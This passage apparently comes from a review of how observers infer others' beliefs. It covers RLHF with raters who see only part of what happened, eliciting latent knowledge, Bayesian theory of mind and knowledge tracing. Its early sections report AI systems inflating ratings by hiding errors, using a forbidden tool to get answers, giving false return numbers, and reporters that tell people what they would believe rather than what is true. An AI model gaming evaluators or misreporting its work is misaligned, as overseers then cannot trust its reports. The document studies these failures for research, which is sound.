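Lang and colleagues call hiding errors in this way deceptive inflation. They define it by comparing a policy with a reference policy, in this case the best one available. The overestimation error of a run is the amount by which its score exceeds its true value, or zero if the score is too low. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and average score are both higher than the reference policy's. The assistant that hides errors has an average overestimation error of 4.5, and the honest one has none. The definition does not require an intention to deceive, so a system can meet it by repeating whatever scored well.

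A more sceptical rater creates a different problem. If she thinks a log without errors has only a 0.7 chance of coming from a clean run, she scores a clean run 7. Suppose the assistant can also produce a very long log that proves nothing went wrong, but the log annoys the user, so the run is worth 8 instead of 10. The rater can see exactly what happened, so she scores it 8. Training then favours the long log, although the user would be better off with the short one. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, which they define as behaviour that the rater underestimates less on average than the reference, but that has a lower true value. They compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard he has worked and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

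They prove that whenever partial observation leads training to a worse policy, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, provided that the same run always produces the same observation. The learned policy has a higher average score than the best policy but a lower true value, so its gap between score and value must be larger. That gap equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error, so the learned policy must have a larger overestimation error, a smaller underestimation error, or both.

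There is some evidence that real training has this effect. Lang and Forré cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which language models misled people who had little time or expertise to check their answers and programs. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded three small language models for correct answers without checking how the models reached them. Use of a forbidden tool that revealed the answers rose from under 1% to at least 99.7%. The reward was automatic, so the experiment demonstrates the incentive but provides no evidence about what human raters believe.

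Raters who read only a system's final report can also miss failures that did not come from training on ratings. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a model that was asked to return goods to Amazon and gave specific return numbers, although the execution log contained only errors.

### What a known belief leaves open

The obvious remedy is to include the rater's belief in the calculation. Suppose the developers know that she gives a log without errors a 0.9 chance of being clean, and that she scores it 9. If a is the value of a clean run and b the value of a run with hidden errors, they know that:

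0.9a + 0.1b = 9

The true values, 10 and 0, fit this equation. But so do 9 and 9, which would mean that she doesn't mind hidden errors, and 8 and 18, which would mean that she prefers them. A system that adopted either wrong answer would still hide errors, even with an exact account of her belief.

Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for what remains undetermined, which is the set of all changes to the values that would leave every score the same. Here, lowering the value of a clean run by 1 and raising the value of a run with hidden errors by 9 changes the score by 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 9 = 0.

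A second kind of log can remove the ambiguity if the rater believes something different when she sees it. Suppose some logs that show no errors end abruptly, and she thinks these are as likely to hide errors as not. If she scores them 5, then 0.5a + 0.5b = 5, and only 10 and 0 fit both equations. This works only if she doesn't care about the abrupt ending itself. Tsakas needed the same sort of assumption for the wife's bet on the placebo.

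The developers' account of her beliefs need not be perfect. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. How small the errors in the assumed beliefs must be depends on how much the rater's beliefs vary. If the developers assume 0.85 instead of 0.9 for the ordinary log, they will infer values of about 10.7 and −0.7, which is close enough. But if she had thought the abrupt logs 88% likely to be clean, and so scored them 8.8, assuming 0.89 instead of 0.9 for the ordinary log would give values of 11.2 and −8.8.

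In 2024, Lang and colleagues tested the remedy on four versions of the installation problem. They simulated the rater and gave the learning program her exact beliefs. The corrected method found the best policy in three cases, while ordinary RLHF learned a worse one in all four. The corrected method failed in the fourth case because the rater's values were still ambiguous. They were also ambiguous in one of the three successes, which the researchers attributed to luck. The experiment shows that the calculation can work when the rater's beliefs are known, but not that anyone can find out what a real rater believes. It also assumes how she turns beliefs and values into choices, which, by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, cannot be inferred from her choices alone.

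### Beliefs as strengths of features

Lang and Forré suggest describing a rater's beliefs in terms of features, the higher-level properties she cares about, because nobody reading a log assigns a probability to every sequence of events that could have produced it. For code, these features might be whether it works, how simple it is and whether it has a security hole. The code's true value is calculated by multiplying the actual strength of each feature by how much the rater cares about it, then adding up the results. Her score is the same sum, but with the strengths she believes are there.

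In one of their examples, an engineer rates pieces of code and overlooks a security hole in one of them. Suppose she gives that piece 5 because it works. If she never notices a hole in any other piece, her scores contain no information about how she feels about security holes. A system could conclude that she likes them without contradicting any of her scores.

The remedy is to have her also score a second piece of working code, with a hole she does notice. Suppose she gives it −3. Noticing the hole lowered the score by 8 points, so a system with information about what she overlooked can correct the first score from 5 to −3.

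In general, the ratings are enough if the actual feature strengths in anything the system might do are a weighted sum, with positive or negative weights, of the strengths she believes she has seen. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if it leaves no ambiguity. The condition can be met with little data. In their example, a child cares about four features of stories, and ratings of four suitable stories reveal how much she likes each feature. The condition also allows raters to miss some faults, as long as they sometimes recognise each kind of fault that matters.

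Developers are unlikely to know exactly which features a rater has in mind. Lang and Forré prove that a substitute model is enough if it can represent both the true values and the rater's scores, whatever she cares about, and itself leaves no ambiguity. Making the model more flexible helps with the first condition but usually makes the second harder to meet, because it leaves more possibilities open.

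They illustrate this with a simulated hand that has to press a button on a small square board. The rater sees the board from below, so she can't distinguish some positions from their mirror images. If the substitute model allows mirror-image positions to have different values, one could be worth more and the other less without changing any of her scores. Requiring mirror images to have the same value removes this ambiguity. The model then gives the right values even if the rater doesn't think in terms of board positions.

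For real systems, Lang and Forré propose using the internal activations of a large AI model as the substitute features. Developers would show the model what the rater saw and find the weights on its activations that best predict her scores. They would then show it the full record of what happened and apply the same weights. This might be enough when the rater only lacked information. But if she saw the code and missed the hole, the model might notice the hole and so misrepresent her belief. Lang and Forré suggest asking the model to read the code as a typical human evaluator would, or using an earlier, less capable version. They have not tested either idea, and they note that a model can imitate a person's answers without its activations coming to resemble that person's beliefs.

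### Reporting what a person would believe

Another approach is to give raters better information, so that there are fewer mistakes to correct. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating the consequences of a system's behaviour so that raters can judge it with hindsight. Raters could also ask the system what happened. The rater is then the observer and the AI system the observed agent, and the question is whether training can make the system report what it knows.

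*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow. For each plan it considers, the system predicts what the vault's camera will show, and people judge whether the predicted video looks good. One plan might let a thief take the diamond and rig the camera to show it still in place. To predict that video correctly, the system must in some sense know about the rigged camera. The problem is how to get the system to tell people that the camera is rigged.

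The natural method is to train a reporter, an extra part of the system that can read its internal calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People would train it on simple cases in which they are sure of the answer, and hope that it goes on to answer correctly when they are not. But two very different reporters would do equally well in training:

- A **direct translator** finds what the system knows about the diamond and puts it into words.
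- A **human simulator** works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and says that.

The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only when people would be wrong. If somebody asks about the installation with hidden errors, the direct translator will report errors. The human simulator will report a clean run, because the rater thinks a clean run is 90% likely. If the raters made some mistakes in the training cases, the human simulator would score better in training, because it would reproduce them. This is awkward for anyone who wants to correct ratings by modelling what raters believe, because a human simulator needs exactly such a model.

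Christiano and colleagues worked at the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, and developed the problem as a game. One side proposes a way to train an honest reporter, and the other looks for a situation in which it would fail. None of the proposals survived:

- **Use better-informed labels.** A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people and then labels the videos truthfully. A reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer would often be wrong. But one that imitates an extremely thorough viewer, who checks for every trick known to people, could pass the training and still miss a trick that nobody understands.
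- **Prefer simpler reporters.** Simulating a person's reasoning seems more complicated than translating. But if the system thinks about the world in very unfamiliar terms, perhaps tracking atoms instead of people and objects, the translation could be the more complicated of the two.
- **Prefer reporters that answer early.** A direct translator can answer as soon as the system has worked out what happens to the diamond, whereas a human simulator seems to need the finished video. But imagine a thief who rigs the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can tell. It is then settled that people will believe the diamond is safe before it is settled whether it is.

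These arguments show only that each method could fail, not that it usually would. Christiano and colleagues chose this demanding standard because they feared that methods that work on today's AI systems might suddenly fail once systems understood much more than people. The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas and received 30 proposals from 25 people in an early round. It awarded eight of them a total of $70,000, but it also published counterexamples to several further approaches.

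Five years later, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gave a more formal reply. It defines an honest answer as the one that the system itself considers most probable, and proves two results about systems that always score as well as possible on the training measure. First, if the evaluator makes mistakes in a learnable pattern during training, every such system will simulate the evaluator. Second, if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, training may still produce a system that simulates the evaluator when the method uses only behaviour and does not otherwise favour one successful system over another.

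The second result is only about what may happen, so training could still usually produce honest systems. In one of Friedl and colleagues' examples, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect and gets every label right. A system trained on these labels could learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say. Both fit the labels equally well, so nobody can tell which it has learned until it is tested on code with a bug too subtle for her to find. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the system share the same concepts, so they leave out the difficulty of translating a description in terms of atoms into human concepts.

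Their proof does not cover training methods that examine a system's internals, and some researchers have looked there for a way to separate what a system knows from what it says. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, instead tried changing what a system is told about its evaluator. If a system will say what its evaluator wants to hear, developers could tell it that the evaluator can't be fooled. Developers attach to each training example a description of how reliable or biased the feedback is. When people use the system, developers describe the evaluator as reliable, even though the system never had such an evaluator in training.

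Experiments with remedies like this are few and small. In one, Harris and colleagues trained a language model to check a user's answers to one-digit addition problems, but rewarded it for agreeing even when the user was wrong. Models trained without descriptions of the evaluator accepted 47.9% of wrong answers. With accurate descriptions, and a strict evaluator described at the end, the figure fell to 21.6%. This is an average over nine training runs. In six, the model learned to respond to the description, and in the other three it went on agreeing much as before.

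In the other experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased ones. Another AI model judged 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels. The original model, which was not trained on the slanted articles, scored 82%, so the labels prevented only part of the drop. The researchers had also put the biases into the training data themselves and could describe them accurately. Developers who rely on human raters would first have to find out what those raters tend to miss.

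## Experiments on people judging what another person knows

Most people can often tell what somebody else has missed, and psychologists have studied how they do it and where they go wrong. In many of these experiments, the researchers control what an agent can see, then ask participants what the agent thinks or will do. The researchers therefore know what the agent had a chance to learn, but they don't always have a right answer to score participants against, because the agent is often a character in a story or a shape on a screen.

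### A student looking for lunch

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) showed people animations of a hungry student on a campus. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but it has only two parking spots, and one may be empty. From his office, the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one.

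Participants judged that he liked Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and that he had set out thinking the Mexican truck was probably in the far spot. Nobody could have reached these answers just by noting what he walked towards, because the Mexican truck was not on campus that day.

A simplified version of the reasoning can be done by counting. Suppose the student is sure, rightly or wrongly, what is in the far spot, and always heads for his favourite of the trucks he thinks are there. He could rank the three trucks in six ways and hold three beliefs about the far spot (Lebanese, Mexican or empty), which makes 18 combinations. He would walk round the building only if he thought the far spot had a truck he preferred to the Korean one, which is true in six of them. If he then sees the Lebanese truck and turns back, he must prefer Korean to Lebanese. Only one combination remains,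 in which he ranks the trucks Mexican, Korean, Lebanese and expected to find the Mexican one in the far spot. The participants chose the same combination. If all 18 were equally likely at the start, the probability that Mexican is his favourite rises from a third to a half when he rounds the building, and to 1 when he turns back.

Baker and colleagues' model, which they call Bayesian theory of mind, does the same with degrees of belief. It treats the student as a planner who can see only part of the world, and it makes three assumptions about him:

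- He sees whatever is in his line of sight.
- He combines what he sees with what he already believed, using Bayes' rule.
- He weighs how much he would enjoy each truck, and how likely it is to be there, against a small cost for every step. He usually takes the best action but sometimes takes another.

These assumptions predict actions from a state of mind. To go the other way, the model inverts them:

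Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

A is what the student does, D is his desires, P is what he sees and S is the actual situation. B stands for his beliefs before (B₀) and after (B₁) he looks. From right to left, the terms are the probabilities that he started with these beliefs and desires in this situation, that he then saw P, that seeing it changed his beliefs to B₁, and that someone with those beliefs and desires would act as he did. The model multiplies the terms for every candidate combination and scales the results so that they add up to 1.

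The same term contains both his beliefs and his desires, so any evidence about what he wants also changes the conclusion about what he thinks. The formula also includes the situation, so the observer can learn about the world by watching him. For example, if she couldn't see the far spot but saw him go round the building and not come back, she could conclude that a truck was there and that he liked it better than the Korean one.

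### How closely the model matched people

In the first experiment, 16 participants watched 73 of these animations. They rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had originally thought was in the far spot. In the second, 176 people recruited online saw only the path an agent took and had to work out where three food carts were. They knew that the agent preferred Afghani food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, that the Afghani and Burmese carts might be closed, and that the agent would search until it found the best open cart.

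One agent looks at the north spot, walks on until it can see the west spot, then returns north and eats there. The north cart must be Burmese, because the agent would not have walked on from an open Afghani cart or settled for Colombian food without checking the east spot. The agent also stopped looking for the Afghani cart after seeing the west spot, so that cart must be there and closed. Participants overwhelmingly chose this arrangement, which was also the model's answer.

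Baker and colleagues compared their model with three simpler ones. The first assumed that the agent already knew where everything was. The second assumed that walking took no effort. The third left out mental states and predicted people's ratings from cues such as whether the agent was moving towards a spot. The table shows how strongly each model's predictions correlated with the average human ratings, where 1 is a perfect linear match.

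| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The motion cues predicted people's belief ratings about as well as the full model did. Their predictions fell mostly into two clusters, so they captured which beliefs people thought likely but few of the finer differences. They also relied on ten weights fitted to the participants' own ratings, and in the second experiment they did much worse than the full model even with 48 new weights. The belief ratings alone are therefore weak evidence that people infer beliefs by imagining how someone would plan. The results for the hidden carts are better evidence, because the same theory fitted people's answers to a new kind of question with little adjustment.

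The model's high figure for desires came almost entirely from differences between types of animation. There were seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back. Within a type, the model's predictions were almost unrelated to people's ratings of desire, but modestly related to their ratings of belief.

### From agreement to accuracy

These correlations measure how closely the model agrees with people, not whether either is right. The student was a triangle following a path the researchers had designed, so he had no real beliefs to compare the judgments with. Baker and colleagues also left five animations out of the analysis because no rational agent would have behaved as the student did in them. If people wrongly assume that others act sensibly, a model with the same assumption will match them just as well. Baker and colleagues think that the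 assumption is probably sound for simple tasks like walking to food, but that people may also apply it to decisions that others make badly.

People allow for some mistakes when they infer what another person wants. In experiments reported in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021), participants watched a player use a key on the first of two doors in front of a red gem, which left no way to open the second. They recognised at once that the player wanted the red gem and had failed to plan ahead. A standard model that assumed good planning gave more probability to a yellow gem, because it was the only one the player could still reach. A model of players who plan only a few steps ahead matched participants' judgements well overall, with a correlation of 0.87.

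What people say about someone's beliefs may also depend on what they are trying to explain. *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (2025) models people as favouring statements about beliefs that are accurate, informative and causally relevant to what the agent did. People who do this would tend to leave out beliefs that made no difference to the action.

*Satisficing Mentalizing* (Pöppel and Kopp, 2019) tested models of this kind on 687 recorded successful runs through computer mazes by 122 people. In some runs, the player could see the whole maze and a single exit. In others, the player could see the maze but not which of four exits was the right colour, or could see the exit but only the nearest parts of the maze. The researchers knew what each player had been shown and could check how well a program predicted the player's next move.

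A full Bayesian model, which covered every combination of goal and belief, did worse than a program that switched between simple models. The switching program started from the assumption that the player had all the information the program had. It tried another model only after the player had made enough surprising moves. Its average error score was 34.2, against 43.7 for the full model, and it ran more than ten times as fast. The full model kept so many possibilities open that its predictions were rarely confident.

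The advantage was largest when players could see everything, and it disappeared when they didn't know which exit was which (48.8 against 48.9). The researchers also designed the simple models to suit the three situations, which would be harder to do outside a laboratory. They tested the inferred beliefs only indirectly, by scoring predicted moves, reasoning that a program with a wrong idea of the player's beliefs would predict badly.

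### Tracking knowledge without beliefs

Some psychologists think people take a similar shortcut. deAlwis (2025), in *SSPP 2025*, summarises the view that people read minds in two ways. In factive mindreading, an observer attributes states that have to be true, such as knowing that the apple is in the box. In nonfactive mindreading, she attributes states that can be false, such as believing that it is there. On this view, factive mindreading is fast and easy and develops early, because the observer can use her own picture of the world and note which parts the other person shares.

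Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2026), in *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources*, asked when this short cut would be the best strategy. In their simulated task, somebody puts an item in a random one of several boxes, and an actor may or may not see this. Occasionally the item then moves to a random box, possibly the same one, and the actor never sees the move. The actor goes to the box where it last saw the item, or guesses if it saw nothing. An observer, who knows where the item is now, has to predict the actor's choice.

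The observer could take account of three facts: whether the actor saw the item go in (A), whether a later move took place (D), and which box the item went into first (B). Together they make up the data X. The observer has limited capacity, so it compresses X into a simpler representation, Z, and predicts the actor's choice, Y, from Z and the item's present location, S. Quillien and Taylor-Davies look for the compression that does the following:

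maximise I(Y; Z | S), subject to I(X; Z) ≤ C

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first expression measures how much Z helps predict the actor's choice when the observer already knows where the item is. The second measures how much detail Z retains about the scene, and it can't exceed the capacity, C. Computer scientists call a problem of this form an information bottleneck.

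Recording which box the actor has in mind is demanding and usually redundant. If the actor saw the item go in and it has not moved, the actor has in mind the item's present location, which the observer already knows. The table uses one of the paper's settings, with three boxes, a 20% chance that the actor sees the item go in and a 5% chance that the item later moves.

| What happened | How often | Where the actor goes | What a purely factive observer predicts |
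|---|---|---|---|
| Actor saw the item, no later move | 19% | The right box | The right box |
| Actor did not see the item | 80% | Any box | Any box |
| Actor saw it, then it moved to another box | 0.67% | The original box | Any box |
| Actor saw it, then it left its box and returned | 0.33% | The right box | Any box |

The factive observer sorts every case into "knows" or "doesn't know", which takes about 0.70 bits of information on average. An observer that records which box the actor has in mind needs about 1.04 bits. With ten boxes it would need 1.39, while the factive observer would still need about 0.70. An observer with a capacity below 1.04 bits therefore can't record the actor's belief perfectly, but the factive observer makes poor predictions only 1% of the time.

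The shortcut was best for observers with little capacity when unseen moves were rare and the actor did not usually see where the item went. Its advantage grew with the number of boxes. The shortcut saves capacity by reusing information the observer already has, so it did not emerge when Quillien and Taylor-Davies made the observer use some of its capacity to track the item's present location.

Observers with low capacity typically made two errors. When the actor had a false belief, they predicted that it might go almost anywhere, with a slight bias towards the item's real location. They made nearly the same prediction when the item had left its box and returned, although the actor would go straight to it. Once the item had moved, they stopped treating the actor as knowing where it was, and they did not resume when the item came back. In the second case, an observer that took in nothing about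 the scene did better, because it always leaned towards the item's real location.

The second error is more distinctive, because an observer who tracked beliefs would have no reason to make it. Quillien and Taylor-Davies point out that in experiments with exactly this structure, chimpanzees and rhesus macaques have failed to predict what someone will do, though they succeeded when the person really knew. Young children fit the model less well. In false-belief tasks, they tend to say that the person will look where the object really is, and the model's bias in that direction is probably too weak to explain this. The paper had no participants of its own, so the match is with earlier experiments by other researchers. Researchers also still disagree about whether primates attribute beliefs.

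When unseen moves were rare, observers with high capacity often tracked knowledge by default and recorded the content of a belief only when it was false, or true only by luck. Adults may do something similar. They answer questions about what someone knows at least as quickly as questions about what someone believes. Questions about knowledge would probably take longer if adults had to work out the belief first and then check whether it was true.

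### Judging others by what you know yourself

An observer who uses her own knowledge to estimate another person's can forget to exclude what the other person doesn't know. Psychologists call this error the curse of knowledge. In the best-known demonstration, from Elizabeth Newton's 1990 doctoral thesis at Stanford, participants tapped the rhythms of well-known songs on a table for listeners to identify. The tappers predicted that listeners would name about half of the songs, but the listeners named only 3 out of 120.

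In Newton's study, people who tapped out songs predicted that listeners would name 50% of them, but listeners named only 2.5%. The study has an unusually clear ground truth, because the listener either names the song or doesn't. But it is an extreme case, since the tapper hears the tune in her head while the listener hears only knocking. The size of the gap is therefore not a guide to how much people overestimate what others know in general.

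Other demonstrations have found smaller effects. In 2007, Susan Birch and Paul Bloom told adults about a girl called Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and leaves. Her sister then moves the violin to another container and rearranges the containers. Participants who were told that the violin was now in the red container, which stood where the blue one had been, thought Vicki more likely to look there than did participants who were told only that it had moved. Those told that it was in the purple container, which stood somewhere else, showed no reliable bias. Rachel Ryskin and Sarah Brown-Schmidt repeated the experiment in 2014 with many more people and estimated that the true effect was less than half the size reported in the original study.

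The psychologist Raymond Nickerson proposed a general account of such errors in 1999. In it, people start from a model of their own knowledge and adjust it for anything they think is unusual about what they know, which gives them a model of what people in general know. They then adjust this model for what they know about the particular person, and keep adjusting it as they learn more. The errors arise because people adjust too little, especially when they don't realise that a piece of their knowledge is unusual. For example, a doctor may remember that patients haven't studied anatomy but forget that "chronic" is a technical term.

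Nickerson thought it was reasonable to start from one's own knowledge, because people who live in similar circumstances know many of the same things. Stephen Hoch found related support for this in a 1987 study of opinions, in which married couples would have predicted each other's preferences better if they had given their own answers.

People sometimes fail to allow for what another person doesn't know, even when they know exactly what that is. In the director task, which Boaz Keysar and his colleagues developed, a participant moves objects around a set of shelves on the instructions of a "director" on the other side, who can't see all of them. In a 2003 version, the participant first hid a roll of sticky tape in a paper bag, and so knew that the director didn't know what was in it. The director then asked for "the tape", meaning a cassette tape that both of them could see. In four such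 trials, 71% of participants tried to move the bag at least once, and 46% did so at least half of the time. Pöppel and Kopp note that Keysar attributed such errors partly to the limits of working memory.

Later work qualified this result. Daphna Heller and colleagues found in 2008 that listeners could use the director's perspective within a fraction of a second. If the director can see two ducks of different sizes but only one of the two boxes that the listener sees, she has no reason to call the box "big". Listeners who heard "the big" began looking at the larger duck before she had finished the phrase. In 2017, Paula Rubio-Fernández questioned whether the task measures thinking about other minds at all, since a participant could do well just by ignoring the shelves that the director can't see. The bag experiment still shows that someone can know what another person doesn't know and fail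 to use that knowledge.

### Imagining the other person's view, or asking

*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) tested the usual advice for understanding another person, which is to imagine being them. The researchers described several of their tests to 336 people, and 68% expected following this advice to make judgements more accurate. They then ran 25 experiments in which participants tried to read emotions from faces, spot fake smiles and lies, or predict which jokes, films or activities someone would like. In the main comparison, half the participants were told to imagine being the other person, and the rest received no special advice or could use any method they liked.

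Across all 25 experiments, imagining the other person's perspective made people slightly less accurate, by 0.23 standard deviations. They did try harder, and they took longer to answer in the tests with strangers' faces and videos.

The last experiment also tested asking the other person directly. One member of each of 104 couples predicted, on a seven-point scale, how far the other would agree with 20 statements, including one about wanting to spend a year in London or Paris. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about either all or half of the statements.

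| What the predictor did | Average error (points) | Exactly right, out of 20 | Thought they had exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any method | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half (two groups) | 1.15 and 1.21 | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asked about all | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Those who asked about half of the statements improved only on that half, as we would expect if they learned particular facts rather than gaining a better general sense of their partner. However, the researchers had chosen statements whose answers were largely unrelated. Talking may also have brought the couples' opinions closer together, since partners who discussed everything gave more similar answers afterwards than partners who could use any method.

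People had little idea how much asking had helped them, as they rated their confidence about the same in every group. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a review of research on judging other minds, recommends asking as the most widely effective method, and also finds that people seem largely unable to tell when they are using a method that works. This may be partly because confidence depends on other things. CRAE's *Metacognition facilitates theory of mind through optimal weighting of trait inferences* (2025), a summary of research by Emily Long and colleagues, reports that people's confidence in judging someone depends partly on how similar to themselves they think that person is.

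Most of these tests, however, were about opinions, tastes and feelings, and the results for knowledge are different. Four of the experiments included the story of Vicki's violin. Participants told to imagine being Vicki thought she was less likely to look first in the red container, giving average chances of 17% to 30%, compared with 21% to 39% for those without the instruction. None of the four differences was statistically significant alone, but together they were. Eyal and colleagues left this task out of their overall figure for accuracy because the only possible error in it is relying too much on one's own knowledge.

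That makes the task a good model of the tapper's problem. Imagining can help an observer who already has the information she needs and has to discount something the other person never saw. But she can't use it to find out what her husband thinks about Paris, or whether a new colleague has read a report.

Asking people what they know has limits because they can be wrong about it. Someone who has misunderstood a report may sincerely say that they have understood it. The last experiment avoided this problem because it concerned the partners' opinions, on which they were authorities, and used their own ratings as the ground truth.

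## Estimating a learner's knowledge from scored answers

A teacher can test whether a pupil understands fractions by setting her a sum instead of asking whether she understands them. Tutoring programs do the same, and since the 1990s many have used each scored answer to update an estimate of what the pupil knows. Researchers call this knowledge tracing. *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing* (2021) identifies the first version as Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson published in the mid-1990s. Kostanian and Beklaryan (2026), in *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model*, note that tutoring programs still use it.

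### From answers to an estimate

Bayesian knowledge tracing assumes that a pupil either has or has not mastered a skill, such as adding fractions. For each skill, it uses four probabilities:

- **Initial mastery (m)** is the probability that a pupil has the skill before she starts practising.
- **Learning (t)** is the probability that a pupil who lacks the skill acquires it at any one attempt.
- **Slip (s)** is the probability that a pupil who has the skill answers wrongly.
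- **Guess (g)** is the probability that a pupil who lacks the skill answers correctly, whether by luck or by some half-right method.

The program starts with p = m, where p is the estimated probability that this pupil has the skill. After each answer, it applies Bayes' rule:

after a right answer, p′ = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]

after a wrong answer, p′ = ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − g)]

It then allows for the chance that she learned something from the attempt:

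new p = p′ + (1 − p′)t

Suppose the estimate is 0.4, with a guess probability of 0.2, a slip probability of 0.1 and a learning probability of 0.1. If the pupil answers correctly, p′ is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75, and the learning step raises it to 0.775. If she answers wrongly, p′ is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.48), or about 0.08, and the learning step raises it to about 0.17.

Many programs let a pupil move on when the estimate reaches 0.95. In this example, she would get there with three right answers in a row, which would raise the estimate to 0.775, 0.945 and then 0.989. If she then got one wrong, the estimate would fall only to 0.92, because a slip would be a much more likely explanation than three lucky guesses. If she got every question wrong, the estimate would never fall below 0.11, because the model assumes that she might learn from every attempt. Van de Sande (2013) derives this lower limit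 in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*.

### The same scores from different amounts of knowledge

Developers can't observe the four probabilities directly, so they estimate them from many pupils' answers. Beck and Chang (2007), in *Identifiability*, pointed out that very different values can predict the same performance. The first four rows of the table give their three examples, and the other rows follow from the formulas.

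| | No guessing | Some guessing | Frequent guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial mastery | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Learning | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Guess | 0 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Slip | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Right at the first attempt | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Right at the sixth attempt | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Have the skill by the sixth attempt | 74% | 62% | 42% |
| Right at the second attempt, if right at the first | 95% | 74% | 58% |

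A school that looked only at the percentage of right answers at each attempt could not tell whether 74% or 42% of its pupils had the skill by the sixth attempt. A program that gave these pupils practice until the average estimate passed 0.95 would give them eight more rounds if it assumed frequent guessing than if it assumed none.

Van de Sande explains why the percentages agree. After n earlier attempts, the proportion of pupils who answer correctly is:

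(1 − s) − (1 − s − g)(1 − m)(1 − t)ⁿ

Initial mastery and guessing affect this only through the product (1 − s − g)(1 − m), which is about 0.42 in all three columns. A change in one hidden quantity can cancel a change in another, as with Mira and Jonas's choices about the umbrella.

However, the ambiguity disappears when developers use each pupil's sequence of answers instead of the class average, as the last row of the table shows. If nobody ever guesses correctly, a pupil who gets the first question right must have the skill, and has a 95% chance of getting the second one right. If guesses often succeed, one right answer is much weaker evidence that the next will be right. Doroudi and Brunskill (2017), in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, used an existing mathematical result to show that the full model is identifiable under mild conditions. Beck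 and Chang's claim that more data would not help therefore holds only for the averages.

### Values that contradict their names

Doroudi and Brunskill think the real difficulty is what they call semantic model degeneracy, in which the values that best fit the answers make no sense as descriptions of learning. For example, if the guess and slip probabilities add up to more than 1, a right answer lowers the estimated probability that the pupil has the skill. They showed that such values can arise when pupils learn differently from how the model assumes, a problem that more data can't correct.

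Beck and Chang analysed records from 360 children who used a program that listened to them read aloud, treating each of 3,532 words as a separate skill. For about a quarter of the words, the standard method gave a strangely low probability of learning, 0.002 or less per attempt. Its estimates implied that a child would have to read the word "Rome" 5,306 times to master it.

To fix this, they gave the program a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before it has any answers. Under the prior, for instance, children were unlikely to learn a word either at once or almost never. The estimate for "Rome" fell to 16 readings. The new values also agreed better with word frequency in English, which the program had not used. Children should start out knowing more of the common words, and frequency now accounted for 16% of the variation in estimated initial mastery, up from 1%.

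Researchers usually score a program's predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. On children whose answers the program had not seen, AUC rose only from 0.614 to 0.620. The absurd values had predicted the answers almost as well as the sensible ones, so a researcher who checked only the predictions would probably not have noticed the problem.

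The researchers chose the prior partly by their own judgement, and a different group might have chosen another. Some tutoring programs instead limit the guess probability to 0.30, but two of the three columns in the table still meet that limit. *StanBKT* (2026) provides software that calculates a range of plausible values for each quantity, including the pupil's mastery, instead of a single best estimate. A teacher could tell from a wide range that the answers are not enough to settle whether the pupil has mastered the skill, although the range also depends on the prior.

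Kostanian and Beklaryan tested whether a more elaborate model could measure forgetting. They fitted it to records of real pupils' practice, and the forgetting rates it estimated for different topics correlated at 0.83 with the topics' difficulty. People might well forget hard material faster, but the correlation survived when they shuffled the order of the answers, which should have destroyed any evidence of forgetting. They concluded that the "forgetting rate" mostly measured how often pupils got each topic wrong. The model could fit frequent mistakes with a high forgetting rate whether or not pupils had forgotten anything.

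They recovered simulated pupils' true rates almost exactly by designing a practice schedule with breaks, so that forgetting could show, and periods of work on one topic at a time. Their proof covers only two topics and assumes that the observer can see mastery directly, which no school can do. Still, it suggests that a planned break followed by a test would reveal more about forgetting than millions of answers from ordinary practice.

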